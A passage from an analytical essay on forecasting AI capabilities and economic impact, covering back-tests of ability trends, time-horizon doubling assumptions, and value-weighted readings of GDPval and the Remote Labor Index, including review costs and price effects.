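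Leaving out tasks that are still unsolved at the end of the test can bias the measured forecast error. Suppose a forecaster predicts that ten tasks will each take 12 months. After 18 months, models have solved four of them, in nine months on average, and failed the other six. The forecasts were three months too late on average for the solved tasks, but at least six months too early for the unsolved ones. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the unsolved tasks correctly.

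It's also easy to let later information in by accident. If the difficulty of a "new" task comes from a statistical model fitted to all results, including those of AI models released after the cutoff, the test will make forecasts look much more accurate than they are.

No published study seems to have run this full test with several task attributes. The tests of attribute ratings described earlier held out tasks and benchmarks, but they measured how well the predictions ranked successes and failures, not how many months the predicted dates were off. Published back-tests mostly check the ability trend, which is half of the forecast.

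### How the trends have held up

The most thorough of these back-tests is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It first fits each curve to only the early data and predicts the later data, then adds one data point and repeats the process. The main score is the average error of predictions up to six months ahead.

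On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best and there was no sign of acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

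The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues tried a simpler back-test. They chose a hard case, extending their trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Including the sparse data from before 2023 made the forecast worse, because progress had been slower then.

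Data from 2026 allow some further comparisons:

| Trend | What it implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ECI line for non-reasoning models | 144 by June 2026 | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Ho and colleagues' growth rate, starting from GPT-5 | 161 by June 2026 (range 159 to 163) | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |
| METR's long-run trend (207 days per doubling) | 2.5-fold longer horizons in nine months | About sixfold |
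| Four-month doubling | 4.8-fold longer horizons in nine months | About sixfold |

The first row shows how far a wrong growth rate can shift the predicted date. The line for non-reasoning models wouldn't reach Claude Fable 5's score until about May 2029, three years after the model came out. No plausible improvement in measuring task difficulty would correct an error that large.

The second row is encouraging, although it covers only ten months, and Ho and colleagues' data already included the first three months. No model set a new record between Claude Fable 5 in June and 1 September, when the trend line stood at 165. That isn't yet a miss, because the line runs only through record-setting models and the published band is for the next record-setting model. The gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was longer, at 15 weeks.

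The last two rows use Thomas Kwa's estimate, in his January note, of how much horizons had grown since the time horizon paper appeared. That estimate is rough because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covers more than a factor of ten. The growth could therefore have been little more than twofold. METR's later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 makes the slower trend less likely.

Kwa stands by the paper's long-run doubling time of six to seven months and its forecast of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030, but the recent results suggest an earlier date. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would have to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours. That would take until spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, or until May 2027 at four months. Both dates are for tasks like METR's and assume that the 12-hour figure is right.

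### Whether doublings get easier or harder

The calculations so far have assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model that lets this time vary, with a setting for how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Kwa points out that there is little data for choosing this setting, and that changing it alone can move the model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is an AI system that could take over an AI company's programming.

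A much simpler calculation shows why the setting matters so much. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

$$6 \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} \text{ months}$$

(or simply 6n months if r is 1). With invented values of r:

| Each doubling takes | Months for 3 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 16 | 39 |
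| The same time (r = 1) | 18 | 60 |
| 10% more time than the last (r = 1.1) | 20 | 96 |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest scenarios differ by only about four months, which is far too little to distinguish them when a single model's horizon can be off by a factor of two. After ten doublings, they differ by almost five years. With r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. In Epoch AI's back-test, several accelerating curves predicted the next six months well, so the data couldn't single out one of them either.

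There is a good theoretical reason to expect doublings to get easier eventually. An AI system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Kwa accepts this argument, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up starts. Ho and colleagues mention that progress could slow if developers can't keep increasing computing power as fast as before, and could speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research.

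One of the AI Futures model's developers replied to Kwa that the range is wider than 2028 to 2050, because the model also allows doublings to get harder, which can delay the date indefinitely. If doublings stay equally hard, that developer's other settings give a date of 2035, though the developer didn't think it deserved much weight. The date also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder needs, which people disagree about a lot too. A tenfold difference in that horizon is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 20 months if each doubling takes six months.

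Noticing a change of pace early would help, but it's hard to do reliably. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a twofold acceleration within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. A forecaster who changed g after every signal would often be adjusting for an acceleration that hadn't happened.

### Extrapolating productivity or revenue

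Some forecasters would rather extrapolate something closer to the effects they care about. Kwa has worked on a simple model that tracks how much AI speeds up people's work. If AI does a fraction f of the work and takes up none of a person's time, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

so AI that does half the work doubles output, and AI that does 90% multiplies it by ten. Kwa suggests estimating f from records of real coding sessions, from controlled experiments, or by asking people at AI companies. Repeating the measurement over time would give the growth rate.

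Speed-up is measured in real jobs, so using it avoids the step from benchmark tasks to real jobs. Kwa notes that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can do. The AI Futures developer thought that coding speed-up could make time horizons obsolete, or at least be much stronger evidence, but said the group didn't have the capacity to estimate the trend in speed-up.

The early data points are the hardest to use. Suppose AI does 20% of the work today, and the odds f/(1 − f) quadruple every year. The speed-up then rises from 1.25 today to 2, 5 and 17 over the next three years. If AI does only 10% of the work today, the speed-up rises from 1.11 to 1.4, 2.8 and 8. Telling a speed-up of 1.25 from one of 1.11 would take a fairly large experiment. The formula also leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the AI's work.

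Revenue is easier to observe. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling, and it includes fuzzy work that benchmarks leave out, since customers decide whether the result was worth paying for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the hope that an extra ECI point at the frontier might translate into a certain amount of revenue, which would make an acceleration in the index easier to interpret.

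AI companies' revenue can change for reasons unrelated to their models' abilities. If customers use eight times as much AI and the price halves, revenue rises only fourfold. Revenue can also grow for years as more companies adopt abilities that models already have. A revenue forecast also has to estimate how much AI companies would earn once an automated coder exists. If revenue triples every year and reasonable estimates of that amount differ by a factor of ten, the predicted dates will be about two years apart.

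## Estimating how much economic value is within AI's reach

To estimate how much paid work AI can do, a forecaster needs to know what tasks are worth as well as when AI will be able to do them. A task's value is a poor guide to its difficulty, but it is useful as a weight in this estimate, since a $10,000 project should count for more than a $50 one.

If a task is worth v and AI completes it with probability s, the share of the total value that AI completes is

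$$\frac{\sum vs}{\sum v} = \bar{s} + \frac{\text{cov}(v,s)}{\bar{v}}$$

where a bar means an average over all tasks. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of tasks. This gives the average of vs divided by the average of v. The covariance is defined as the average of vs minus the product of the two separate averages, so the average of vs equals that product plus the covariance. Dividing by the average value gives the right-hand side.

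The covariance is positive if AI does better on more valuable tasks and negative if it does better on less valuable ones. If it is zero, the share of value equals the average success rate, and a score in dollars earned adds no information beyond the pass rate. This is roughly true of SWE-Lancer if price is as weakly related to success as METR found.

Suppose a job has three equally large groups of tasks, on which AI succeeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The last column of the table uses the basic success model, with ability assumed to grow by one unit a year.

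| Value per task in the three groups | Calculation | Share of value completed | When the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 | 50% | now |
| 1 : 2 : 7 | (0.9 + 1.0 + 0.7) / 10 | 26% | in about 18 months |
| 7 : 2 : 1 | (6.3 + 1.0 + 0.1) / 10 | 74% | about 18 months ago |

All three rows have the same tasks, difficulties and rate of progress, but the date when AI can do half of the work, measured by value, differs by up to three years.

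### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks attach dollar values to work well beyond software. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task's value is its estimated hours multiplied by the occupation's median wage, so it measures the task's length, adjusted for pay.

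Experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional on a public subset of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers. The index's 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. The researchers left out physical work, work whose results take long to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and output that graders couldn't inspect in a web viewer.

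An AI deliverable passes if at least two of three graders judge that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because graders who each rejected a random 97% of the work would agree about as often. However, the researchers also audited every deliverable that the graders had passed.

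| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of the value | Hours × median wage | Cost reported by the freelancer |
| Best score at release | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score in November 2026 | No newer human-graded score found | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

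The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a comparison for Epoch AI. The November score, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects, comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%, so the latest jump comes from a single model.

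Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen partly because agents were given more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so better models must account for much of the later increase.

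Newer GDPval results mostly come from a version by Artificial Analysis in which an AI judge compares models with one another. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. These rankings include no human work, so they don't measure what share of tasks a model does as well as a professional.

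### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between the two results isn't due to testing different models.

Brand and Burnham suggest that longer tasks and models' weakness at multimedia work are part of the explanation. The Center for AI Safety later grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long freelancers had taken to complete them, and found that models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, which is evidence against the explanation based on length. For example, transcribing music can be quick for a professional but impossible for current models, while a piece of digital art may take a person hours and a model minutes. The Center concluded that the time horizon method doesn't work on this benchmark.

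Length may still matter within each kind of work. If the longest projects are in fields where models are strong, the effects of length and field can cancel out. But a forecaster who knew only the hours could barely have predicted which projects an agent would complete, and price was similarly uninformative on SWE-Lancer.

The kind of work therefore seems to be the better explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve producing a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the prompt contains all the necessary information. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design software and check images, sound or 3D models.

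The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If acceptable work counted as a success, GPT-5's score would have been roughly 80% instead of 39%.

Neither score is a share of the economy. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of the occupation's total wages, and Mazeika and colleagues advertised for samples once per category, regardless of how much clients spend on that category.

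### Whether AI does better on cheap tasks

For the Remote Labor Index's first agents, Mazeika and colleagues report both the number of projects completed and the dollars earned, out of a possible $143,991:

| Agent, October 2025 | Projects completed | Share of dollars earned |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
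| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the money was smaller than its share of the projects completed, so the covariance was negative. But the evidence is weak. Manus completed six projects worth $287 on average, compared with about $600 for the whole benchmark. The median project cost $200, so six projects picked at random would usually average less than $600 too. The agents may also have completed some of the same cheap projects, in which case the six rows are not independent evidence.

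The relationship between a project's value and the models' success may have changed since. Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' hours correlate well with their pay, so if success no longer falls with hours, it may not fall with value either. The latest models' share of the dollars could then be close to their pass rate. Publishing the dollars earned by Claude Fable 5.2, which completed enough projects for a useful comparison, would help settle this.

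On GDPval, models' win rates were highest for tasks of less than two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. GDPval calculates a task's value as hours multiplied by a wage, so the covariance between value and win rate is probably negative, unless models do much better in highly paid occupations.

The effect could be substantial because a few tasks account for most of the value. In the public subset, the average task is worth $398, but a quarter of the tasks are worth less than $94, half less than $175 and three quarters less than $386. Even if every task in the lower three quarters were worth the maximum for its range, the top quarter would account for 59% of the value. Suppose a hypothetical model wins or ties on 80% of the lower three quarters and 56% of the top quarter. It would score 74% but could do only about 66% of the work by value.

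Even a weak correlation can have this effect. If r is the correlation between value and success, the covariance term equals

$$r \times \text{sd}(s) \times \frac{\text{sd}(v)}{\bar{v}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation. For single attempts with a 50% pass rate, sd(s) is 0.5, and in GDPval's public subset the last factor is 1.5. A correlation of −0.1 explains only 1% of the variation in success, so it is useless for predicting difficulty, yet it lowers the share of value from 50% to 42.5%. Price's failure to predict difficulty on SWE-Lancer is therefore no reason to leave it out of an economic estimate.

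### The cost of checking the work

GPT-5.2 was about level with professionals on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that AI's economic effects remained muted. One reason is that a client doesn't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what checking does to the savings. A professional's work on one of the 220 tasks costs $361 on average, and GPT-5's costs less than a dollar, which makes GPT-5 474 times cheaper. But an expert needs 109 minutes to review the result, at a cost of $86. If the expert tries the model once and does the task alone when the result isn't good enough, the average cost is

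$$\text{model cost} + \text{review cost} + (1 - w) \times \text{human cost}$$

where w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, this comes to $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The saving shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, using the model costs more than not using it.

By the same formula, the model has to win about 24% of the time for the savings to cover the cost of review. At a 74% win rate, the work would cost about half as much as without AI. Even a perfect model would only cut the cost to about a quarter if review still took 109 minutes. The estimate somewhat understates the savings, because an expert could often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and because it omits the cost of reviewing the human's work. But it also omits the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, so missing one $5,400 mistake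 in every 100 tasks would cancel the savings.

AI also costs more on longer projects. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, more than the average project is worth. The actual cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit.

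Freelancers already do some of this repair work. In a survey for PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Wage to Wallet Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced.

### How reliable the AI has to be

If a review costs $86 and catches every error, it makes sense for the client to skip it when the failure rate times the cost of an undetected error is less than $86. That means a success rate above about 96% if an undetected error costs $2,000, and above about 99.8% if it costs $50,000.

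*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) uses METR's success curve to estimate how much stricter reliability requirements shorten the time horizon. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability, but a naive extrapolation put it at less than a minute at 99%. With METR's usual slope, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 similarly falls from 12 hours at 50% to less than four minutes at 99%. There is very little data at such high success rates, so these figures could be far off.

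People fail too, and Ho accepts that AI should face the same standard. But as explained earlier, the contractors' results on METR's tasks understate how reliable a suitable employee would be.

### When the task is part of a larger job

Ho's other main explanation is that models lack context. Models can write a plausible email in seconds, but many of the emails Ho received depended on earlier conversations or on personal preferences that no model had access to. GDPval's prompts include this kind of context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

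*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls the additional difficulty organisational. Technical difficulty is what remains when workers have the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from others or fit their work around other people's.

For example, an employee may have to determine colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but information from the handbook, the merger agreement and the benefits administrator may conflict, and some of the records may be confidential. An agent could produce the right dates and still do the job badly if it skipped a required approval or shared private information.

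Barres and colleagues looked for six such conditions in 522 prominent benchmarks: dependence on other tasks, scattered information, limited authority, timing, conflicting interests and changing circumstances. The developers of only 118 benchmarks (23%) claimed to include any of them, and about half of those benchmarks included just one. The share was 33% among benchmarks published in 2026. An AI model labelled the benchmarks, and two of the four authors work at Mercor, which develops benchmarks of professional work. More importantly, counting what benchmarks include doesn't measure how much worse AI performs under these conditions. The gap could be large, or it could close quickly once developers train agents for such work.

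The formula adds up the values of separate tasks, so its total can be wrong when tasks depend on each other. Suppose a $5,000 project consists of five steps, each worth $1,000, and AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time. The formula gives a value of $4,000. But suppose the client can use the project only if all five steps are right. If failures are independent, AI delivers a usable project 33% of the time, which is worth $1,640 on average. If failures always occur together, it delivers one 80% of the time. A person who can fix a failed step also recovers much of the loss. Epoch AI reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, so most cases probably involve both AI and a person.

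Steps that AI doesn't speed up can also limit output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. As a rough illustration, if coding originally made up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Deciding what to build, reviewing and testing could account for the rest. But developers may also have written more code per release, or code that mattered less. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that even a count of finished products can overstate the value users get.

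### When the price falls

Once AI can do a task cheaply, competition tends to lower its price, so the old price no longer measures what anyone earns from it. Suppose clients buy 1,000 logos a year at $300 each, then AI lowers the price to $10 and they buy 5,000. Their annual spending on logos falls from $300,000 to $50,000. If demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, clients gain about $870,000 a year: $290,000 in savings on the first 1,000 logos and $580,000 in value above the price paid for the other 4,000. The old spending, the new spending and the clients' gain are each a reasonable measure of economic value, depending on the question being asked.

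AI may be starting to push down freelance prices. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell 13%. Total income from these contracts therefore rose about 65%. The lower average could reflect smaller jobs rather than lower prices for the same work.

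### What to record for an economic forecast

Because AI changes prices, a forecaster should record every task's value as of one fixed date. In the earlier example with values of 7 : 2 : 1, AI completes 74% of the value. If the price of the first group falls by 90% because AI now does most of it, recalculating with the new prices gives 47%, although AI can do as much as before. The Remote Labor Index doesn't adjust its costs for inflation, although many of its projects are several years old. The forecaster should also record how each value was determined, since a client's payment, a freelancer's reported cost and hours multiplied by a median wage can differ a lot.

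Each task also needs an estimate of its difficulty, from AI results or from its attributes. The forecaster then needs to know how value and difficulty occur together in the work of interest. Separate averages aren't enough, as the three-group example shows. One way to record this is to sort the work into groups by difficulty and find out what share of spending goes to each. If group k has difficulty d and a share w of the spending, the share of value within reach of a system with a given ability is

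$$\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\text{ability} - d_k)$$

The spending shares have to come from the company or market in question, such as from payroll or invoices. Using a benchmark's own mix of tasks would assume that its proportions match actual spending.

A value-weighted estimate needs more tasks than a pass rate to be equally precise, because a few expensive tasks dominate it. The Remote Labor Index includes at least one project that cost more than $10,000. Passing or failing that project changes the value-weighted estimate by about seven percentage points, but the pass rate by only 0.4. In GDPval's public subset, task values vary so much that 220 tasks give a value-weighted estimate about as precise as one from 67 tasks of equal value, assuming that success is unrelated to value.

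Researchers can solve part of this problem by sampling tasks from a company's records with probability proportional to their value, so that a $5,000 task is ten times as likely to be chosen as a $500 one. The unweighted pass rate on the sample then estimates the share of total value that comes from tasks AI can complete.
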